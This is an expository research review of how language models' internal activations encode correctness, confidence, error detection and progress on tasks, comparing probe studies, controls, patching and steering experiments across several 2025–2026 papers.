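To measure the total effect, they gave each question to sBERT, a small encoder that turns sentences into vectors and stores very little factual knowledge. They then trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. On five of six datasets its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.70, and on ParaRel, a set of factual prompts, it was 0.83. Subtracting this score from that of a probe on Llama's activations gives an estimate of what the probe owes to the model's own state:

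model-specific part ≈ probe's AUROC − question-only AUROC

Seo and colleagues repeated the measurement after removing some of the shortcuts. They dropped yes-or-no and similar two-way questions from the Mintaka dataset. In ParaRel and in Explain, which asks for longer answers, they trained and tested on different domains.

| Dataset | Probe | Question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
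| ParaRel, new domains | 0.703 | 0.575 | 0.128 |
| Explain, original | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |
| Mintaka, no two-way questions | 0.757 | 0.641 | 0.116 |

The probe that looked best, the one on the original ParaRel, relied least on the model's own state. Its score fell by 0.185 to 0.703 on new domains. Seo and colleagues got 0.731 on those domains with a much simpler signal. They told the model to answer in one word and used the highest probabilities it gave for the first token. On Explain, however, the probe still beat this signal on new domains.

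The subtraction is only a rough guide because AUROCs aren't additive, and when the question-only score is 0.83, the difference can't exceed 0.17. A small encoder may also miss some of what makes a question hard, such as how obscure a person is, and the difference would then still partly reflect the question's difficulty.

The result also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares each probe with the strongest of several classifiers that use only features of the question. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, the probe was 24.9 percentage points more accurate than that classifier for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 4.4 points more accurate for Qwen3-1.7B. A larger Qwen model gave nearly the same margin, so size doesn't seem to explain the difference.

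### Another model's activations as the control

Another language model of similar size is a stronger control than a sentence encoder, because it has learned about many of the same people and places. If its activations predict the first model's errors equally well, the prediction doesn't depend on anything private to the first model.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own and each other's successes on MMLU. They trained the models directly on correctness labels instead of fitting probes. Given only the question, the two models were about equally good at predicting either model's successes. When the input also included the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little or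 no privileged knowledge of their own correctness.

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide privileged knowledge. Their experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. It had four steps:

1. Each model answered every question, and the researchers marked the answers.
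2. They saved each model's activations at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer.
3. To predict whether Llama, say, would be right, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on Gemma's and Qwen's activations for the same questions. All these probes had the same labels, namely whether Llama was right. They also included a model built to produce text embeddings.
4. They subtracted the best AUROC among the other models' probes from that of Llama's own probe.

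On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage in predicting its success. Gemma's activations predicted its success on factual questions somewhat better than the alternatives did, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success. Gemma may therefore just encode questions in more detail.

The models agreed too often for this comparison to be conclusive. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe that predicted Gemma's success perfectly from Gemma's activations, but had no information about Llama, would still be right about Llama on about 80% of the factual questions. We would expect equal scores if neither model had privileged knowledge, but they could also occur if both did.

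Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. This removes questions that are easy for both models or too hard for both. It also means Gemma's success can't stand in for Llama's, since Llama fails on every one of these questions that Gemma gets right.

Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions in the training set, then tested them only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. They did not retrain the probes on these disagreements because the two models' labels there are exact opposites. A new probe on Gemma's activations could learn to detect Gemma's success and predict the reverse for Llama. It would score well by using Gemma's private information, and the comparison would again hide any information private to Llama.

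On the disagreements, a model's own probe beat the others in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5%. This figure is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the model's own probe closed:

share closed = (own AUROC − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC)

The differences are small. When the researchers added a fourth model, Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8% of the distance from the best outside probe to a perfect AUROC. This works out to a layer-averaged AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. At the best layer, the advantage was 0.081. Even a model's own activations contain little information that helps predict disagreements.

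There was no such advantage in mathematics. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, probes on other models' activations mostly did better than probes on the model's own, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. MATH also showed no advantage, with more than 2,500 disagreements per pair, so a lack of data can't fully explain the result. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect, while success on facts depends on what a particular model has memorised. The advantage for facts fits this suggestion, since it was near zero in the early layers and appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network.

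The test doesn't determine how much of the advantage comes from each model. A probe on Gemma's activations learns to treat Gemma's success as a sign that Llama will succeed too, which is always wrong on questions where only one of them succeeds. Some of the gap may therefore come from a misleading signal in Gemma's activations rather than a helpful one in Llama's. That would still be evidence of private information, but about Gemma rather than Llama.

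Much of the ordinary correctness signal also seems to be familiarity with the things a question mentions. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence listing its names and nouns, then used the activations for that sentence to predict success on the original question. The probe kept 75% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA but none on GSM1K, where the nouns are things like savings accounts.

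In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that even a large private signal would not show that a model introspects, because introspection also requires the model to represent something about its own states. Judging whether a review is positive depends on hidden states too, but nobody calls that introspection. They also re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A classifier given only the input embeddings did as well as the models, so predicting the labels didn't require privileged knowledge.

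### Recalling something and being right

If the private signal for facts reflects memory, it may show whether the model has learned anything about a subject rather than whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) test this distinction in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* One example is the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The right answer is Honolulu, but text about Obama mentions Chicago so often that a model may answer "Chicago". The same association gives a correct answer when the question is where he taught law. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person, however, may name a plausible city that has no connection to that person.

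Cheang and colleagues collected 12,293 factual prompts and sorted Llama-3-8B's wrong answers by whether they depended heavily on the subject of the prompt. For each answer, they blocked attention to the tokens naming the subject and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. This gave 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 unassociated errors and 3,506 correct answers.

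They then tested how well five methods could separate each kind of error from correct answers. Three were probes on the model's internals. The other two used the probability of the answer and the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

| Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
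| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five methods detected unassociated errors well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but did much worse on associated errors, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Page views alone, with no information from the model, reached an AUROC of 0.87 on unassociated errors, so much of the probes' success on those errors could come from recognising obscure subjects. Associated errors, which the probes detect worst, were most common for well-known subjects. For the most popular third of subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. For the least popular third, 94% of answers were unassociated errors.

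Training a model to refuse ran into the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

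The sorting method partly creates the similarity between associated errors and correct answers, because it selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. But Cheang and colleagues point out that corrupting parts of the computation not used in the sorting also affected both similarly. The best probe's 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the activations contain some information about whether an associated answer is true. But the probes mostly detected whether the model was using something it had learned about the subject.

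### Two answers to the same question

A model that samples several answers to the same question will sometimes produce both right and wrong ones. The question's difficulty is the same for every answer, so it can't explain a probe's success at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

Kirin made this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. In an earlier test, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning could predict whether the model would answer a logic question correctly. To find out how much of the probe's success came from the question's difficulty, Kirin generated 1,164 new questions and gave the baseline six facts about each one, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof.

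Across questions, the hidden states added little. The baseline, which combined token probabilities with the six facts, reached an AUROC of 0.681. The hidden states alone reached 0.683, and adding them to the baseline raised it to 0.734. The 95% confidence interval for that gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, which includes zero, so the experiment didn't establish a gain.

Among 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe therefore detected something besides the question's difficulty. The most likely alternative is that it detected how early the model answered. In 78% of the pairs in the full set, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the rest.

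The visible text also contained this information. A simple classifier using word frequencies in the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the 73 pairs. The result also may not generalize, because the probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% with another version of the model, neither distinguishable from chance.

Holding the question fixed still doesn't ensure that a probe tracks the truth. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) took one right and one wrong answer to each question from four models. Lu subtracted the wrong answer's activations from the right one's and averaged the differences to get a direction. Lu then asked each model whether it believed its answers and examined cases where it was confidently mistaken about whether they were right. A direction for correctness should score right answers the model rejected higher than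 wrong answers it endorsed.

Lu found the opposite when applying directions from mathematics to questions about film actors, and vice versa. In all eight tests, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for this reversed order. The tests used only cases where the model's verdict conflicted with the correct one, and they involved a change of subject, so they don't show that correctness probes usually behave this way. But they do show that a direction built from correctness labels, with difficulty held constant, can follow the model's own verdict when that verdict is wrong.

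### Which controls a new probe should pass

Another control measures how much hidden states add to the information available from the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the question, the answer text, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers into one baseline. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on a task that required recalling catalogue numbers for security flaws and attack techniques, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The probes alone had scored higher on the first task than on the second, so a probe's own score is a poor guide to how much it adds.

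Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give an extreme example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* A small Qwen model answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from some premises, although half of the conclusions did not. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Much of that information was also in the model's output, where the difference between the scores for "YES" and "NO" reached an AUROC of 0.89. Changing the threshold on that difference, without using any activations, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

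Each control excludes a different explanation for a probe's success:

| Control | What passing it rules out | What may still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Beats a classifier on the question's text | Topic, format and wording | Difficulty that a simple classifier misses |
| Beats another model's activations where the two models disagree | Difficulty common to both models | Familiarity with the subject |
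| Ranks right above wrong answers to the same question | Any property of the question | Clues in the visible text |
| Improves on a baseline of answer text and output probabilities | Information that the baseline already extracts | The model's mistaken belief in its answer |
| Detects associated errors | Mere familiarity with the subject | Clues in the answer's wording |
| Follows the truth where the model misjudges its answer | The model's own verdict | Question or answer features that differ between the cases |

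The claim researchers make about a new probe determines which of these tests it needs to pass. A probe meant to flag errors should do better than a predictor that uses only the text and output probabilities, or there is little reason to read the activations. Such a probe can legitimately use question difficulty, but researchers should report results on associated errors separately, because a good overall score can hide near-chance performance on them.

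Showing that a probe reads privileged knowledge requires more evidence. If the probe reads activations during or after the answer, researchers should compare right and wrong answers to the same question and include a strong classifier on the visible text. This comparison doesn't work for a probe on the last token of the question, because its score is the same for every answer sampled afterwards. That probe should instead outperform probes on other models' activations where the models disagree. Ashuach and colleagues' probes did this for facts by a small margin. Their result is the best evidence here that a correctness probe can detect something specific to the model. Showing that a probe detects truth, and not just the model's belief, also requires cases where the two conflict.

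## How does a model form and use confidence in a finished answer?

Before a model answers, it can only estimate its chance of being correct from the question, which *CALIBER* (2026) writes as P(correct | question). Afterwards, it can also use its reasoning and answer to estimate P(correct | question, reasoning, answer). The second estimate is closer to checking one's own work, and researchers at Google DeepMind have traced in some detail how a model forms it.

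### Computed on request or stored in advance

When a model is asked how confident it is in an answer and outputs "80%", it may have computed its confidence only after the request, from the question and the answer. Or it may have computed its confidence as it finished the answer and stored it in its activations, then simply retrieved it when asked. Kumaran and colleagues tested these two hypotheses, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers.

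The prompt contained a trivia question, the answer the model had given in an earlier run, a line break, and a request to rate that answer in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:". The two tokens that matter here are the newline right after the answer and the final colon, where the model produces its rating.

The newline is a good place to test the hypotheses because it comes before the request for a rating, and tokens can't attend to later ones. If a confidence signal at the newline influences the rating, the model must have computed that signal before processing the request. However, the prompt opens by announcing an answer the model gave earlier, which might itself encourage an assessment, so the test doesn't establish that the model assesses every answer it writes in ordinary use.

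### Tracing confidence through the network

In the first experiment, Kumaran and colleagues steered the model with a direction they computed by averaging the activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average for 25 rated "No chance". All fifty answers were correct, so the direction couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the direction at the newline raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the newline had no effect. These results count against the idea that confidence first appears when the model reaches the request.

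Steering adds an artificial signal, so the next experiment used patching to test the newline's own activations. It replaced the answer's tokens with averages, then restored one token at a time. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. The newline therefore holds information about confidence that the model can use even without access to the answer.

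Kumaran and colleagues then ran the reverse test to check whether the model normally uses that information. They replaced only the newline's activations with an average. This partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly around layer 25, so the model does normally draw on the newline.

Another possibility was that the newline stores the content of the answer, and the model uses that content to work out its confidence later. The researchers tested this by moving the newline's activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence case lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. The effects were largest at layer 26. To control for the disruption that any foreign activations would cause, the researchers also swapped activations between cases with similar confidence. Since the question and answer in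 the prompt stayed the same, a difference in content can't easily explain why the rating moved towards that of the other case.

The last experiment blocked attention between specific tokens to trace the route the information takes. Blocking the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token, so the colon doesn't compute confidence directly from them. Blocking the colon from attending to the newline changed up to 21% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. The information seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

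These results came from a shortened prompt. In the original prompt, more than a hundred tokens separate the newline from the colon, and blocking the direct link between the two had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the tokens in between. When the researchers cut off all later tokens from the last token of the answer, 50% of ratings changed. When they left only the newline connected, 20% changed. This suggests that the newline relays much of the information but not all, and Kumaran and colleagues describe storage as the dominant mechanism rather than the only one.

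The newline had the same special role in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and MMLU. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping also worked at the newline, but replacing the newline's activations with an average had no effect. Probes could also read confidence from the end of the written reasoning, so the model probably had another copy of the confidence signal to use.

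### First-order and second-order confidence

The stored signal might just copy the probabilities the model gave to its answer. Researchers who study decisions in people and animals call this first-order confidence, meaning that the same signal selects an answer and determines confidence in it. Second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer, which can conflict with the signal that selected it.

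Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1. It answers "Sydney". If it computes its confidence from the same probabilities, it can report 50% confidence, but Sydney is still its best answer, so it has no reason to switch. A second evaluation, of the question and the finished answer together, might give Sydney 0.2 and Canberra 0.7, and the model could then detect the mistake. Similarly, a person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

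A first-order system can detect some errors, although the argument is sometimes stated as if it never could. If its best answer has a probability of only 0.3, it can infer that the answer is probably wrong. It can't find that another answer is better if answers are only one token long. With longer answers it may be able to, because choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely whole answer.

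In Gemma, stated confidence reflects more than the answer's probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues found that six summaries of the token log-probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the newline's activations explained a further 38 percentage points. The researchers also intervened at the last token before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first word, but the rating did not change. The extra information at the newline might reflect how familiar the answer looks, or how inclined the model is to defend it, rather than whether it is true.

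### Noticing errors and correcting them

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, examined whether the signal at the newline also helps a model catch mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, marked it correct or incorrect with a "Y" or "N", and made a second attempt. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always produced its most likely tokens, so the improvement didn't come from random sampling.

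The model accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It nearly always changed the wrong answers it rejected. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time.

The researchers trained probes on the newline's layer-30 activations to predict each stage of this process. They compared the probes with behavioural measures: the probability of the answer, the stated confidence and, depending on the stage, either the strength of the verdict or whether the first answer was right. The table gives the AUROCs.

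| What the probe predicts | Behavioural measures | Probe at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The model's verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed answer is right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict on its own answer, not how well it predicts whether the answer is right. A probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would still mark 68% of the wrong answers as correct, because the model does. As a test of correctness, the yes-or-no verdict would have an AUROC of only about 0.65. Across all answers, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and 0.46 with correctness. The result is good evidence that the model's verdict is largely determined before anyone asks for it, which fits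 the earlier finding about stored confidence.

The probe was much less successful at predicting corrections. Among the 856 wrong answers that the model changed, the probe scored 0.614, while the behavioural measures were no better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the activations encode whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. The signal is weak, although Qwen 2.5 7B gave a similar result, with 0.679 for the probe and 0.575 for the behavioural measures.

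The same probe method predicted corrections better, at 0.81 to 0.86, when the researchers replaced the model's answers with wrong ones written by GPT-4o. But in that experiment the model could usually succeed by repeating its original answer. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the model could answer the question correctly, rather than whether it could correct its own mistake.

The planted answers also help explain why the model accepts so many of its own errors. On the same set of questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible planted ones, 11% of on-topic but clearly wrong ones, and 2% of unrelated ones. Its own errors are by definition answers it found plausible, and they occur on questions where its knowledge failed. The planted errors covered all the questions, including the many that the model could answer. A bias towards its own work may contribute,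 but the comparison doesn't show whether it does.

Patching showed that the newline can support error detection. After the researchers removed the answer's content, restoring the newline's activations at layer 30 recovered about 74% of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But replacing only the newline's activations with an average made no difference. Doing the same to the answer's last token severely damaged this ability in the early and middle layers, and replacing both did more damage in some middle layers than replacing the last token alone. The newline seems to hold a second copy of information available at the end of the answer, so suppressing the signal would require intervening in more than one place.

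### Commitment and correctness

The signal at the newline predicts the model's verdict far better than it predicts whether the model will correct itself successfully. Other experiments show a similar gap between the answers a model will stand by and the answers that are correct. Kumaran had models answer questions and state their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to give a user the answer or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted this later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, while a probe at the same position predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles.

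Stated confidence was also a better predictor of whether a model would commit to its answer than of whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC that averaged 0.16 higher across eight models. This gap alone doesn't settle what stated confidence measures. A model that estimates its chance of being right and holds back whenever the estimate is low would also show such a gap, because it bases its decision on the estimate.

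For the four models that did not reason before answering, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that log-probabilities could explain. Log-probabilities were the best available measure of the evidence for an answer. The remainder still predicted whether a model would hold back its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. So stated confidence in these models includes something that affects whether they stand by an answer but has little to do with whether the answer is right.

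This kind of signal also carries over between subjects. Lu, whose correctness directions followed the model's verdict when the verdict was wrong, also computed a direction for the verdict itself. Using activations from before the model was asked to judge the answers, this direction separated those it later endorsed from those it rejected. When Lu computed the direction on mathematics and tested it on film actors, or the reverse, it predicted the verdict in all eight tests, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93.

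A model's activations can hold information about correctness that its verdict doesn't capture. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) asked three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to judge answers to mathematics problems, and trained a correctness probe on activations from the same prompt. If a reviewer could check only the most doubtful 5% of answers, choosing them by the probe's score would catch more errors than choosing them by the model's own verdict score in all six comparisons. The difference ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points in the share of all errors caught, with a median of 7.4. However, the probe had correctness labels from the same dataset, and it did worse when trained on one set of problems and tested on the other.

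Confident errors are the hardest test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) selected answers to financial questions that models repeated when asked again. A probe on activations from before the answer separated the right answers from the wrong ones better than signals from the model's output did. Using the answer as well gave a smaller further improvement for two of the models. Because most of the advantage was present before the answer, it may come largely from recognising kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong.

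### Does confidence affect what a model does?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on their confidence by giving four models the same 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions twice. The first time, the models had to choose one of four answers. The second time, they could also choose a fifth option, declining to answer. The researchers measured confidence as the calibrated probability of the chosen answer in the first run, so the option to decline couldn't have affected it.

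GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions when it was allowed to. Its confidence in the first run predicted which ones it declined, and the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. Declining raised its accuracy only a little, from 63.7% on all questions in the first run to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer.

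To test whether confidence causally affects when a model declines to answer, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence at the last token before its answer. The answer options were already in its context, so the experiment concerns confidence just before an answer, not after it. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as one would expect if the push towards high confidence led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

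The way the researchers built the steering direction weakens the conclusion. They contrasted cases where the best answer was much more probable than declining with cases where the two were close in probability. The direction may therefore encode a preference for answering over declining as well as confidence in the answer, and steering either one would change how often the model declines.

A similar problem affects the statistical breakdown of the result. It attributes 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from declining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But the probability of declining largely determines whether the model declines, so the 67% doesn't separate confidence from the choice it is meant to explain. The experiment shows that a direction related to confidence controls the behaviour, but it is less clear that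 confidence alone does so.

The researchers also told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o declined more often at higher thresholds, but it didn't follow them exactly. When its measured confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%, even though its confidence was above the threshold.

The models stated their confidence in a separate step after the first run. In all four, stated confidence helped predict whether the model declined to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the calibrated probabilities, but it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated probability, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. A model can therefore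 use its confidence consistently even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

### When stated confidence is uninformative

Some models state nearly the same confidence for every answer. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller relative of the model in the newline experiments, on 1,000 trivia questions. It got 57.2% right but gave a rating at the top of the scale 97.7% of the time. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance. A measure of the spread of the probabilities for the answer's first token reached 0.701, and probes on the activations scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and token.

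Such a gap depends partly on the method of comparison. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that changing the method can make either stated confidence or token probabilities look better for the same answers. In Cacioli's experiment, however, all six probes beat stated confidence, and a rating that hardly varies can't separate many answers under any method.

Cacioli then tried to train the model to report its confidence. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and set a target confidence based on the share that were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following his preregistered plan, he kept only questions where the most common answer was right. This removed nearly all the low targets, so the model learned to output 95% almost every time. Its AUROC fell to 0.509, and its accuracy on the trivia questions dropped by 7.6 percentage points.

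In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli put the excluded questions back, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Training on the same targets in shuffled order gave 0.501, so the improvement came from matching the targets to the questions. The model now gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. Answers rated 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those rated 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so the ratings are useful for sorting answers but too extreme. Accuracy fell again, this time by 7.5 points.

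The trained ratings may depend little on evaluating the finished answer. For 85% of the training questions, the ten sampled answers were either all correct or all incorrect, so the question nearly determined whether an answer would be correct. The model could have learned to give low confidence on questions it usually gets wrong, regardless of the answer it had just given. The probes' accuracy may also come partly from differences between questions, since Cacioli did not compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

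## Do models track whether an unfinished task is going well?

A model that works on a problem for thousands of tokens could use an estimate of its prospects long before it has an answer to check. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a standard term for this estimate. The value of a state is the reward the system can expect from that point on. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a partial solution is the chance that the model will go on to finish it correctly:

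V(partial solution) = P(final answer is correct | partial solution)

Researchers can estimate the value of an unfinished attempt, meaning its chance of success, by running the model many times from the same point. If 7 of 10 continuations reach the right answer, the value is about 0.7.

Value differs from confidence in a finished answer, such as the signal Gemma stores at the newline, because it also depends on what the model will do next. A solution with an arithmetic slip still has a high value if the model usually notices and fixes such slips. A correct first step has a low value if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

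### A direction built from a guessing game

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a value signal in Qwen3-8B. They needed text in which the chance of success changes at a known point, so they used a guessing game. The player rewrites a paragraph to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash or naming a musical instrument, and the user replies "+1" or "-1". The criterion stays the same across paragraphs, so a player who has discovered it can succeed on the first try from then on.

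Qwen didn't play the game itself. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote 300 conversations in Qwen's style using 50 criteria, with the discovery at a randomly chosen paragraph. The researchers then ran these conversations through Qwen and saved its activations for the first paragraph after the discovery. Suppose the criterion is a dash and the paragraph is "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The words before the dash don't yet satisfy the criterion, and by the words after it the paragraph does. The value axis v is the difference between the two, averaged over all conversations:

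v = average of (mean activation after the criterion is met − mean activation before it is met)

A text's score on the axis is the average cosine similarity between v and the activations of the text's tokens. On 25 new criteria, the axes from layers 21 and 22 separated tokens after the decisive point from tokens before it with an AUROC above 0.95.

So the axis doesn't depend on the particular criteria used to build it, but this test can't establish that it measures value. The "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph than the "before" tokens, so a direction that encoded position could also score well. In addition, the player states the correct criterion before starting to write, so the chance of success is already high before the dash. The axis may therefore encode that a requirement has been met more than it encodes an expectation of success.

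Jiang and colleagues also passed the axis through the unembedding to see which tokens it makes more likely. The top 30 include Chinese expressions for "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points", which the researchers describe as encouragement. But the two highest-scoring tokens mean "other issues" and "omission", so the list is hard to interpret.

### Tests on mathematics and code

Tests outside the game are more informative. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen attempt 455 problems from AIME, the American mathematics competition, and then asked it many times whether each answer was correct. The axis scores on the last ten tokens before the reply separated the answers Qwen mostly endorsed from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75. When the researchers wrote the reply themselves, "yes" scored higher than "no". The order reversed when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, so the axis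 doesn't just track affirmative words.

The label here was the model's stated belief rather than the answer key, as it was for the probes that predicted Gemma's verdicts on its own answers.

The axis was also related to backtracking. Of 4,550 attempts at the problems, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually", which the researchers counted as a sign that the model was reconsidering. On average, these attempts scored lower than the others at the same stage of the text, and their scores dropped sharply just before the phrase.

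Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with versions that had logical bugs, syntax errors, shuffled lines, or variables renamed to single letters. The correct version usually scored higher on the axis. The gap was largest for shuffled lines, at 1.05 standard deviations, followed by renamed variables, at 0.69. Logical bugs and syntax errors were harder to distinguish from correct code. The score therefore fell more when variables were renamed, which doesn't normally change what a program does, than when a bug was introduced.

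To find out whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers steered Qwen along it at layer 21. Steering up made Qwen more likely to say that a partial solution would reach the right answer, and it suppressed backtracking. Steering down had the opposite effects. In programming tasks, steering up produced shorter solutions with fewer comments, while steering down produced longer ones with rambling explanations. Steering at several neighbouring layers had similar effects.

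These are changes in how the model works and presents its answer, and none of them measures accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to decide whether repeatedly sorting parts of one string can produce another. Qwen wrote a long program when steered down, a short one when steered up, and a medium-length one without steering. All three are wrong. Sorting "21" once produces "12", but each program classifies this as impossible.

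### Training can raise value without better work

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether further training changes what scores highly on the axis. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They trained 50 versions of Qwen, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. Nothing in the training referred to the value axis.

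The researchers next wrote each option into the model's reply in turn and compared the scores. The preferred word scored highest in 21% of trials before training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The rate rose for 44 of the 50 words. The effect also appeared in ordinary sentences containing the word. In ten versions trained to avoid a word, that word scored lowest in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%. Behaviour changed much more than the scores did. The trained models picked their preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%, so the axis captures only part of what they learned.

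Using a preferred word also affected unrelated work. When the researchers told 20 of the trained models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes). Words that the models had learned to avoid had the opposite effect, and other words had neither effect. Steering up and down the axis would produce the same pattern.

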